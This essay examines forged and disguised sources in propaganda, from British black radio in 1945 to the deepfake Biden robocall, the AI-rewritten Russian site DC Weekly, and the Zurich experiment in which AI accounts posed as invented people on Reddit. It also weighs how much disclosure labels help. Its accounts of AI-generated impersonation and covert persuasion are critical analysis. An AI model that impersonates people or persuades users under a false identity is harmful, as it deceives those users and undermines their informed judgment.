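In the spring of 1945 Sefton Delmer's team began impersonating real German stations instead of inventing them. They used Aspidistra, the transmitter that carried Calais, by then boosted to 600 kilowatts. German stations went off the air during raids. Because the British knew the bombers' routes, they could predict which station would go silent and when, then switch Aspidistra to its frequency and carry on in its place. Their announcers copied the real station's rhythm and intonation.

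According to *Black Boomerang* (2019), an online account that shares its title with Delmer's memoir and takes his side, Delmer had wanted to announce a ceasefire this way. His superiors refused but allowed him smaller operations. Then Churchill was furious to read in an American forces newspaper that the BBC and Radio Luxembourg were telling German civilians to stay put. Delmer's unit got the job of driving the civilians onto the roads, where they would block the German army's retreat.

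Rowen lists three evenings of forged announcements. On 30 March the British broke into the Berlin and Hamburg frequencies to warn that the Allies were making false telephone calls from occupied towns to unoccupied ones. The broadcast told listeners to ring the supposed caller back before acting on any telephone instruction. On 8 April listeners in Hamburg and Leipzig heard that forged banknotes were in circulation. The following evening, announcers encouraged people to evacuate to seven supposed "bomb-free zones" in central and southern Germany.

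The advice to confirm orders by telephone was sound. The British gave it because, if every office confirmed every order, the orders would take effect late and the extra calls would strain a telephone network that was already half-crippled.

German radio responded by repeating the warning "The enemy is broadcasting counterfeit instructions on our frequencies," followed by an official announcement. The warning was true, and it reached the people who might hear the forgeries because it went out on the frequencies the British were using. But the British soon opened their forgeries with the same warning.

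From then on the warning could not help listeners tell a real announcement from a forged one, because both began with it. Listeners needed authentication, which is proof that a message comes from the source it names, in a form the British could not copy. An announcer's words probably could not provide that proof, because a fluent German speaker with a stronger transmitter could have repeated them.

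The German air force had much the same problem. FCDO Services' *Aspidistra*, a short history from a British government body, describes how German speakers working for the British used the transmitter to pose as ground control and send pilots away from Allied bombers. When the Germans switched to female controllers, the British used women too.

No one knows how many civilians obeyed the announcements. *Black Boomerang* calls the operation a pushover and says Goebbels gave up the fight, but Rowen found only anecdotes. One of his documents is a letter from a Nazi district official complaining to a general that "enemy radio announcements in German transmissions" were helping to finish off morale. The letter is dated 29 March, the day before the first intrusion on Rowen's list, so either the British had started earlier or the official meant something else. By April many Germans also had good reasons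 to flee without any announcement.

### President Biden's voice in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November. The voice was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of Biden's. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid an acquaintance $150 for it.

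The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, counted 9,581 calls. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script himself and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. Biden's name was not on the ballot because the state was holding its primary in defiance of the national party, and a former state party chair was running a campaign to get Democrats to write him in. Kramer falsified the caller ID so that the calls appeared to come from the former chair's telephone. He told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local number.

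Kramer could not have achieved much under his own name. In a separate statement on the case, one FCC commissioner asked who would have listened to him.

The call did not stop Biden from winning as a write-in candidate, but nobody knows how many people it kept from voting. Three recipients later sued. All had realised that the caller was not Biden, and all voted, according to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). But people who sue over a fake call are probably better than average at spotting one. At least one other recipient seems to have believed it. When the former party chair returned a missed call that evening, a woman said she had heard from President Biden and asked to be taken off the list.

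The borrowed telephone number helped expose the scheme. Kramer had asked for the calls to start at 6.15 pm, and at about 6.17 a puzzled man rang the number's real owner. Ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers had arrived by eight. The former chair spent that evening and the next day correcting the message, and reported it to the state attorney general in the morning. By then the news media were covering it, and the White House confirmed the same day that the recording was fake. Many voters could have learned the truth before the polls opened, because Kramer had impersonated real people who could deny it.

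The legal response took much longer. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He testified that he wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI, and argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll. That November, after he failed to appear in court, a federal judge ordered him to pay each of the three voters $7,500. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refuses to pay the voters or the FCC.

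The FCC cannot make him pay on its own. Such a fine is only an initial finding under a Supreme Court decision, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). The Justice Department has to take the case to a federal court, which considers it afresh.

### Other imitated officials

In June 2025 someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, contacted at least five people on the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. In a cable obtained by the Washington Post, the State Department warned its diplomats that the impostor was using AI-generated voice and text messages, probably to gain access to information or accounts. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of the five. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and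 were not very sophisticated. The impostor reached far fewer people than Kramer did, but any one of them could have given away valuable information or access.

An earlier case is closer to the forged orders of 1945. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a video circulated online in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) calls this a near miss, because the video was so badly made that it was unlikely to fool many people. Zelensky dismissed it as a "childish provocation". A better forgery would have fooled more people at first, and its influence would then have depended on how far a denial or a warning could undo the deception.

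### Videos that viewers know to be fake

Clark and Lewandowsky tested such warnings in three experiments. In the first two, 175 and 275 Americans watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admitted taking a bribe. In the third, 223 people in the United Kingdom watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat.

Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. A control group in the first two experiments watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. Participants then rated how likely the person was to be guilty and explained their answer. The table gives the percentage who judged the person guilty and cited the video as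 a reason.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | – | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | – | 62.5% | – |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Deepfake, warned and thought it was fake | 53.8% | 44.7% (either warning) | 50.0% |
| Control video | 12.0% | 10.4% | – |

In the second experiment, the deepfake raised the figure by 76 percentage points over the control video, and the specific warning lowered it by 39, or about half of the effect. About half of the people who agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to find the person guilty. A confession is evidence only if the person really made it, so in theory *s* should be close to 1 here as well, and accepting the warning should have removed nearly all of the effect.

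One explanation is that the participants were judging a story. John Carter did not exist, so they may have taken "is he guilty?" as a question about the plot, and people can consider a film character guilty while knowing that the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule this out, although nothing in the participants' written explanations pointed to it. The problem seems serious enough that the figure of one half should not be applied to real politicians, about whom voters already know a lot. The groups who accepted the warning were also small, between 30 and 52 people, and included some who thought only that the video was "maybe" fake.

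*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from two larger experiments with another invented case. Each involved 1,250 people in the United Kingdom, who read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who named a local politician as the driver. A warning lowered their ratings of his guilt, but these stayed well above the ratings of people who had seen no video.

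In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The choice of introduction affected the ratings more than the warning did. The warning had a larger effect when she was introduced as a doctor, which gives some support to the argument for disclosure, since a credible source has more credibility to lose. But the warning and the damaging introduction together removed only about half of the video's effect.

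Video may not make a false story much more effective. In experiments with 443 people, *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared invented political scandals presented as deepfake video, synthetic audio and text. The deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases reduced people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than text.

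All these experiments used confessions, accusations or scandals, which can leave suspicion even after someone disowns them. A forged instruction probably leaves less suspicion. A German who learned that the evacuation notice was British lost his only reason to believe in the bomb-free zones, and a voter who learns that Biden never called has no reason to "save" a vote. Warnings may therefore work better against forged instructions than against forged scandals, if people receive them in time and can tell they are genuine.

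### Signatures and call-backs

A digital signature lets a sender show that a message is genuine, which the German announcers could not do. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed a word of the message. A forger can copy an old message with its signature but cannot sign a new one without the secret key. The public also needs to know whose key it is, so a trusted organisation has to certify that it belongs to, say, a particular broadcaster.

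American telephone companies have had to use a system of this kind on their internet-based networks since June 2021, with some exceptions. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), the company that puts a call onto the network signs the caller ID and grades how much it knows about the caller and the number. An A means it knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not verified that link, and a C means it has no relationship with the caller. The company receiving the call checks the signature and can use the grade when deciding whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious.

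Kramer's calls passed through this system. Lingo Telecom, which put 3,978 of them onto the network, had no good grounds for linking him to the former party chair's number. The FCC accused it of giving 2,000 of the calls an A anyway, which made other companies less likely to stop them. The cryptography worked, since the signatures really were Lingo's, but Lingo had vouched for something it had not checked. It later paid $1 million to settle the case. According to Telecompetitor's *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M*, it also agreed to give an A only to calls from numbers it had assigned to the caller itself.

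Even an accurate A-level attestation would have authenticated only the telephone number. If Kramer had called from his own number, the signature would have been correct even though the voice was fake. Authenticating the voice would take a signature on the recording itself from Biden's campaign or the White House. News organisations and government offices can sign their videos and articles in the same way, but a copy made by filming a screen does not carry the signature.

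A missing signature is informative only if nearly all genuine messages have one. Suppose that out of 1,000 messages in a broadcaster's name, 990 are genuine and 10 are forged. If the broadcaster signs half of its messages, 505 are unsigned and 495 of those are genuine, so the audience learns almost nothing from a missing signature. If it signs 99% of its messages, only about 20 are unsigned and about half of those are forged. Signing therefore protects people mainly once broadcasters do it routinely and people, or their devices, regularly check for signatures.

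A call-back check needs no cryptography. The recipient hangs up and contacts the supposed sender through a number or address he already has. A foreign minister who gets a voicemail apparently from the secretary of state can easily check with the American embassy. The number has to come from somewhere other than the message, since a forger can supply one that an accomplice answers. In New Hampshire, people who called the number they were given reached an honest person only because Kramer had used someone else's real number.

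Call-backs also work badly for messages to the public. The former party chair had received eleven calls by eight o'clock, about one for every 870 Kramer had sent out. If most recipients had called back, one person could not have answered them all. The British were counting on the same overload when they told German officials to confirm every telephone order.

### The false name and the AI label

Forging an official voice is the use of AI persuasion closest to black propaganda. Two premises of the argument for disclosure fit it well. The AI persuades through a false source, and correcting the mistake about the source should remove most of the effect of a forged order, though perhaps only half the effect of a forged scandal.

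Telling people they are hearing an AI does not correct their mistake about who sent the message. If Biden's campaign had used a synthetic version of his voice with his permission, the label "AI-generated" would have been accurate, and the message would still have come from Biden. Kramer could have hired an impressionist and truthfully promised that his call contained no AI. The announcers who took over Hamburg's frequency in 1945 were human. In each forgery, the audience needed to know that the person or station named had not sent the message. In the passage of the injunction against Kramer quoted by Free Speech For People, a group that helped the voters sue, the court barred him from any "deceptive and coercive robocall campaign" that intimidates voters, wording that would also cover a human mimic.

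Forgers also have no reason to disclose anything. New Hampshire law already required recorded political messages to identify who sent and paid for them, and Kramer's call identified neither. In the model, *c* (the share of messages that carry the disclosure) is therefore close to zero for forgeries, so disclosure removes almost none of their persuasive effect, however high *s* is. A platform or telephone company could add a label, but it would first have to detect the forgery, which is often difficult.

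If honest senders label their AI content and forgers do not, labels could help the forgers. Spearing and colleagues cite research suggesting that when people see labels on some misleading content, they tend to assume that unlabelled content is accurate. Other studies they cite found instead that warnings about AI make people trust everything less, including what is true. Similarly, when Clark and Lewandowsky put their specific warning on a genuine video of Carter's confession, the share of viewers who found him guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A politician caught on camera could therefore benefit from calling the recording a deepfake.

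## A Russian-run news site posing as American

Steve Kramer's fake Biden call was exposed within a day, partly because he had impersonated real people, who could deny involvement. If an operator invents a source, nobody exists to issue a denial. DC Weekly, a website that posed as a small Washington news outlet from 2021, was an invented source. Its operators later began using a language model to rewrite articles, so researchers could compare the same false source with and without AI.

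### An invented newspaper

Researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina, working with the BBC, exposed DC Weekly in December 2023. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) describes a site with a professional design and a logo showing the US Capitol. Its "About Us" page described a weekly paper more than 20 years old, but no such paper had existed. It listed seventeen authors with impressive biographies, none of whom appears to have been real. The photograph of Jessica Devlin, the "Senior Political Correspondent", showed the bestselling author Judy Batalion, and that of the crime reporter Tina Morris showed a male German IT worker. Like the invented radio station, this invented newspaper fits the deflective source model.

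By mid-November 2023 DC Weekly had published over 40,000 stories, nearly all taken from other outlets. For more than a year the operators copied mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. They automatically replaced the names of these sites with their own, so The Gateway Pundit's founder, Jim Hoft, was described as "the founder of DCWeekly".

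The copied news served as cover for propaganda, as football scores and bomb damage reports had for Soldatensender Calais. From late August 2023, the operators mixed in fabricated stories. Linvill and Warren count twelve by early December, most about Ukraine. Each began as a video of a supposed witness, posted by a newly active social media account.

In one of them, posted on YouTube on 30 September, a woman said she had been an intern at the jeweller Cartier in New York. She claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million there and got her fired, and she showed what looked like the receipt. On 2 October a news site in Burkina Faso reported the video. *The Nation*, a Nigerian newspaper, also published the story, and DC Weekly followed on 3 October. Over the next two days more than three dozen Russian outlets ran it, citing *The Nation*, and the Russian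 embassy in London posted a link to the Nigerian article. People shared the story in English more than 20,000 times on X alone. On 7 October the Italian news site Open showed that the woman was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg who had never worked for Cartier.

Linvill and Warren call this narrative laundering, because it passes a story through several hands to hide its origin, as criminals do with money. The operators used two kinds of false source. DC Weekly was invented, and *The Nation* was a legitimating source, a real newspaper that put its name to somebody else's story. *The Nation* listed the article next to other "sponsored content", but readers who arrived from social media would not have seen that listing.

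DC Weekly had no social media accounts, and Linvill and Warren consider its own contribution to each story impossible to measure. But the network as a whole reached members of Congress. On 24 November DC Weekly published a false story that President Zelensky secretly owned two yachts worth $75 million. The story appeared in more than 40,000 English-language posts. Snyder (2024) noted in written testimony to Congress that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had spread it and that J.D. Vance, then a senator, had used it to justify opposing aid to Ukraine.

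### From copying to rewriting

On 20 September 2023, DC Weekly's operators began using a language model to rewrite articles instead of copying them word for word from other websites. Many of the rewritten articles kept the facts, quotations and pictures of a Fox News article from the same day. The operators did not always check the model's output. Linvill and Warren estimate that fewer than 1% of the rewritten articles contained fragments of the model's instructions. One of these, published on the first day, ended with a note that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" and did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News.

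Other notes mentioned an instruction to write cynically about the American government and NATO, or to favour Republicans over Democrats. At first the model applied the cynicism to everything, so a Fox weather report became "FOX Weather's Exploitative Coverage of Hurricane Lee". The operators also had a model score articles for importance, which probably helped them choose what to publish.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used the leaked notes and the sudden change in wording to date the switch precisely. They had downloaded nearly every article before the site's public exposure, and compared 22,889 of them from April to November 2023. Daily output was 2.4 times as high after the switch. The operators had slowed down in the two months before it, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline, which makes the estimate fairly cautious.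 They could not rule out that something else, such as the number of people working on the site, had changed at the same time.

They also argue that AI widened the range of topics. They used a statistical model that groups words into 28 topics and estimates what share of each article belongs to each one. If *p*ᵢ is the share belonging to topic *i*, the article's entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

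An article about a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is weaker evidence that the site became more varied than it looks, because the score measures the mix of topics within each article, not across the site. A site with one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would score zero.

A separate test showed that the articles' topics changed. A text classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 on how well it fitted a statement such as "The text mentions guns".

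| Subject | Average score, June 2023 (before AI) | Average score, October 2023 (with AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The war between Israel and Hamas, which began in October, could explain much of this, but coverage of guns and crime still rose after Wack and colleagues adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators had also changed where they got their material. Before the switch, they needed articles that already had the slant they wanted. With a language model, they could take an ordinary Fox News report or a Russian-language article and have the model slant it, translating it if needed.

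To test whether the faster production made the articles worse, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They showed the articles to Americans recruited online, balanced by age, gender and party, and kept 880 responses. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

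Reading articles from either period substantially increased agreement with their claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. The website's credibility differed by 1.2 points between the two periods on a 0 to 100 scale (*P* = 0.513). That *P* value implies a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so a small difference is possible but a large one is unlikely.

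Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) had already found in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* that GPT-3 could write highly persuasive propaganda. When a person edited the instructions or picked the best output, it could be as persuasive as the originals by foreign propagandists. DC Weekly adds evidence from a real operation. Its operators gained volume and flexibility from AI, but its articles were already persuasive before they started using it, so AI can't have been what made them persuasive.

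### How investigators found the operator

Linvill and Warren identified the site's operator from technical records. When the site relaunched in April 2021, its domain pointed to an internet address it shared with a group of websites all connected to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who fled to Russia in 2016. The websites included his personal homepage, two that advertised his books, and one for his security firm, Falcon Eye Tech.

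Hosting companies often put unrelated customers on the same machine, so a shared address alone is not conclusive. But an early registration record for dcweekly.org listed "Mark Dugan" as the owner. DC Weekly and Falcon Eye Tech also shared a security certificate, the file a website uses to set up encrypted connections. The first author on both sites was called "Devlin". WLRN (2024) reports that in 2021, before the war, Dougan had used DC Weekly to publish fake articles about his former employer, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office.

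These records connected the site to Dougan but did not show who was paying him. Much better evidence came in November 2026, when hackers published data from his computers. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that a Moscow think tank called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed Dougan's work. In 2022 and 2023, Yuri Khoroshevsky, reportedly an officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running his fake websites.

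An anonymous source provided the leaked data and said it was incomplete. Bernhard (2026) reports in *"Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront"* that the German newsroom CORRECTIV spot-checked the data against other records, and that one person confirmed sending Dougan an email found in it. The leak also contained a simulation of a program Dougan had built to mass-produce disinformation articles with AI.

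### The network after exposure

The operation continued after the Clemson report and the BBC investigation exposed it in December 2023. On 9 March 2024, DC Weekly published a "rebuttal" to the *New York Times* that Recorded Future (2024) lists among its references. By then, similar sites were appearing under the names of other American cities. According to The Kyiv Independent, one was called the Chicago Chronicle, after a newspaper that closed in 1907. In May 2024, NewsGuard's *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* counted 167 sites in what looked like Dougan's network. Euromaidan Press' *Former Florida cop turned Kremlin operative, spreading Russian propaganda* later put the number above 200 and reported that the GRU was paying for servers to run his AI models.

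Once exposed, a deflective source is worthless, but losing it matters only if it was expensive to build. Delmer's stations needed studios, actors and a 500-kilowatt transmitter, while Dougan needed a domain name, a website template and a language model to fill the pages with news.

Dougan did not seem to mind the publicity from an October 2024 *Washington Post* investigation into his work with the GRU. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) quotes his reaction: "God damn, but I love that photo. Lol". He sent the article to all his friends. The European Union imposed sanctions on him in December 2025. By 2026 he was short of money and complaining bitterly about Russian internet censorship, but the wider operation, which researchers call Storm-1516, continued.

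Its methods have since shifted away from invented newspapers. In the summer of 2026 it spread four false stories about the Baltic states, partly through clones of reputable outlets, according to DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026). It also targeted two German state elections and the American midterms. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes two fake videos about a Democratic Senate candidate that appeared in October on a month-old X account with few followers. A network of 15 apparent bots shared the videos, followed by three accounts with large followings. One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. Linvill told NPR that such campaigns increasingly pay influencers who already know what their audience wants to hear.

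### What each disclosure would have told a reader

If a law had required DC Weekly to label its AI-written articles and the operators had obeyed, the label would have applied only from 20 September 2023, more than two years after the site began deceiving people about its origin. A reader who saw it would have learned that Jessica Devlin had not written the article, or had used a language model to write it, but could still have thought that an American newspaper in Washington had published it. The label also would not have applied to the woman in the Cartier video, because she was a real person telling a lie.

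DC Weekly accidentally published notes that disclosed different things about its articles. The note that named GPT-3 as an article's author was an honest disclosure of identity, but it would also have led readers to think the article was connected to Fox News. The notes about writing cynically or favouring Republicans disclosed purpose, which was probably more useful. Another note disclosed that an article had been translated from Russian, which was at least a hint about the operator. But none of the notes that Linvill and Warren reproduce named Dougan or revealed that the site was run from Russia.

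A label reading "Run from Russia" would have corrected the mistake that mattered, which was believing the site was American. It would have contradicted the site's name and history and given readers a good reason to doubt an unsupported story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had yachts. Most readers could also have guessed why a Russian operator would want Americans to read that story. The label would have been just as informative on the articles that people had copied by hand.

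But an operator label has to reach the reader, and text is often copied without its label. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) found RT articles republished on websites with country domains from at least 40 countries, often with no sign of where they came from. It also found more than 3,000 links to identical or nearly identical copies, on 316 domains, in European search results, where RT itself is effectively blocked. DC Weekly had been one of the sites republishing RT articles. With the 2026 midterm videos, X had publicly flagged the original account as possibly hiding its location, which was a hint about the operator. But many viewers presumably watched through the larger accounts, where the flag would not have appeared.

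### What happens when readers learn that a state is behind the message

Most experiments on disclosing a state operator have used RT, which broadcasts under its own name. In *Questioning More*, Carter and Carter (2021) argue that foreign propaganda can shift people's views on foreign affairs more easily than their views on conditions at home, which they can judge for themselves. Americans who saw RT's content became 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to want the United States to withdraw from its role as a cooperative global leader. The effect appeared among supporters of both parties and persisted when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government finances RT.

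This is the strongest evidence that people can know the operator and be persuaded anyway. Disclosure may still have reduced the persuasion without eliminating it. The result is somewhat surprising given older research on source credibility, in which the source mattered most when people knew little about the topic. Perhaps the content explains it, since many Americans argue that their country should do less abroad, and a viewer can agree with RT on this without trusting it.

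Nassetta and Gross (2020) got a more encouraging result with an RT video containing election misinformation. They tested the notice that YouTube puts on such videos, which states that the outlet "is funded in whole or in part by" the government in question. The notice reduced the video's effect, but only when it was prominent enough for viewers to notice. It does not address whether the video is accurate, so it can work only through what viewers already think of state-funded news and of the particular state. Someone with no strong opinion of the Russian government learns only how the outlet is funded.

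Small labels are easy to miss. In a preregistered U.S. experiment, the tags Twitter used for state media had no effect on belief in false claims, apparently because participants rarely noticed them. Fact-check labels did reduce belief in false claims from state outlets, and readers could understand them without having an opinion about Russia.

*Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* (2021), by Jason Ross Arnold, Alexandra Reckendorf and Amanda Wintersieck, tested a case closer to DC Weekly. The researchers showed nearly 1,500 Americans political memes from accounts with made-up names. Some participants also saw an alert saying Twitter had determined that the account belonged to the Russian government or, in a vaguer version, to a foreign government. The alerts made people less likely to believe the memes and to share them, but the effect depended on the participant's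 party, the meme and how specific the alert was. *Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark*, an experiment with real Russian propaganda, found that labelling the posts also made people less willing to "like" them, but only in some groups, defined by where people got their news.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about whether people notice the label. In the model from the first section, a label works only on the share *r* of mistaken people who take it in, so testing a label that nobody notices can't measure *s*, the share of persuasion that depends on the mistake. Suppose a propaganda video raises agreement by 10 points, and a label removes half of that among the people who notice it. The label lowers agreement by 5 points if everyone notices it, but by only 1 point if one in five people do, which an ordinary survey experiment would miss. With 500 people in each group and answers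 that typically vary by 30 points, the margin of error is about 3.7 points.

Some participants in any experiment on RT already know that it is Russian, so they learn nothing from the disclosure. The model's *m*, the share of people who are mistaken about the source, is therefore well below 1. For DC Weekly it must have been close to 1 among ordinary readers, so the RT experiments may underestimate the effect that disclosing the operator would have had there. DC Weekly's readers would also have learned that the newspaper was a fake, which hurts credibility more than state funding does.

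The experiments also measured different things: belief in a false claim about an election, support for a less active foreign policy, and whether people pressed "like". People can like a post because it annoys the other party, whether or not they think it is accurate. Linvill doubts that Storm-1516 changes many minds. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he told NPR, but it is possible to reinforce what people already believe. Partisans who share a story because it reinforces their beliefs have little reason to care who made it.

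### How much an honest operator label can do

An honest operator label usually weakens propaganda when readers notice it, but a good part of the effect seems to remain. The laboratory averages in the first section implied that turning a credible source into a discredited one removes about 70% of a message's immediate effect. The experiments on state media don't suggest that a label removes more than that, and Carter and Carter's results suggest that it can remove much less when the message is an opinion the audience could have heard from an American.

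The label should work better against a story that rests on somebody's testimony. If the Russian operators of a fake newspaper also arranged the video of the Cartier intern, a reader who learns this has almost no evidence left for the shopping trip. None of these experiments tested an invented witness, so how much belief would fall is a guess. Even if readers largely stopped believing the stories about the $1.1 million and the yachts, they might still think that Ukraine wastes American aid, which many people who shared the stories probably thought already.

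## AI accounts posing as people on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write testimony from people who did not exist, and posted it on Reddit without disclosing that an AI had written it. They wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds in ordinary online debates. It seemed to do so several times as often as human users did.

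### The Zurich experiment

The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply has to challenge some part of the opinion. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta". These deltas publicly record who says they changed their mind and which comment persuaded them.

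*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' short write-up, describes an almost fully automated system. The system skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned the others to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.

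The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content. It was then posted after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. More than half of those later disappeared from the forum, and the researchers analysed only the remaining 478.

| Author of the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
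|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The human figure is an average over everyone who replied, and many of them presumably did not try very hard. But the AI's personalised replies also had a higher success rate than 98% of the forum's experts, meaning active users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The researchers checked that the AI's advantage did not come from replying quickly.

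The missing posts are a bigger concern, because people who lost an argument may have been more or less likely to delete their post. A delta is also weak evidence of a lasting change of mind, because the poster had asked to hear counterarguments and nobody checked what they thought a month later.

### The invented people

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces some of the comments. One account posed as a man who had been abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. Another wrote "as a Black man" critical of the Black Lives Matter movement. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, and a fourth claimed to be a trauma counsellor.

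*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) measured how common such claims were in an archive of 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators released with Reddit's permission. (404 Media puts the total at more than 1,700.) Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model classify the comments and checked samples of its work by hand. In 42.9% of the comments, the commenter claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group. The commenter appealed to personal experience in 64.7% and to outside sources, such as laws or research, in 74.8%, so at least 39.5% must have done both.

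Human users do this much less. Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier research on the same forum, which found that most people's counterarguments did not appeal to any kind of authority. The AI accounts may have outperformed people partly because they could produce a suitable life story for any topic. But nobody has tested this. Jaidka and Ahmed studied how the comments were worded, not which ones earned deltas, and the archive does not show which condition each comment belonged to.

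### How the experiment came out

According to the researchers, nobody on the forum ever raised the concern that an AI had written the accounts' comments. This suggests that *m*, the share of the audience mistaken about the source, was high, although some readers may have had doubts they didn't voice. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's automated spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts.

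The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' apology for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible".

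The moderators complained to the university, which had given the lead researcher a formal warning but at first refused to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers* reported that within days the write-up was no longer publicly available and the university said the results would not appear in a journal. Retraction Watch later found that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the ethics committee that reviewed the project.

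The forum's rule was a small-scale test of mandatory disclosure, and it failed. The university researchers did not comply, even though they answered to an ethics committee and had no political cause to promote. None of their messages carried the disclosure, so *c*, the share of messages that do in the first section's model, was zero.

### Why it cannot show that the secrecy mattered

The experiment compared three ways of writing undisclosed AI comments with one another and with human comments. It had no group of users who knew they were reading an AI, so it could not measure *s*, the share of the persuasive effect that depends on readers being mistaken about the source.

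Passing for a person cannot explain why the AI outperformed human commenters, because readers took those commenters for people too, and they earned far fewer deltas. Passing for human may still have been necessary for the AI's success. Its advantage could have come from better arguments, or from false testimony made up to suit the topic, which honest people cannot offer.

A better experiment would have tested four versions of each reply, varying whether it included an invented life story and whether it carried an AI label. Comparing the labelled and unlabelled versions would have shown how much secrecy contributed to persuasion, and whether it mattered more when the reply included a life story.

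### Telling people that the chatbot is human

Other researchers have varied what people believe about the source, though in private conversations rather than on a public forum. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. Each participant then had a short exchange with GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of the belief with facts and evidence. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert".

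Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the description of the source nor making the chatbot sound more human made a significant difference.

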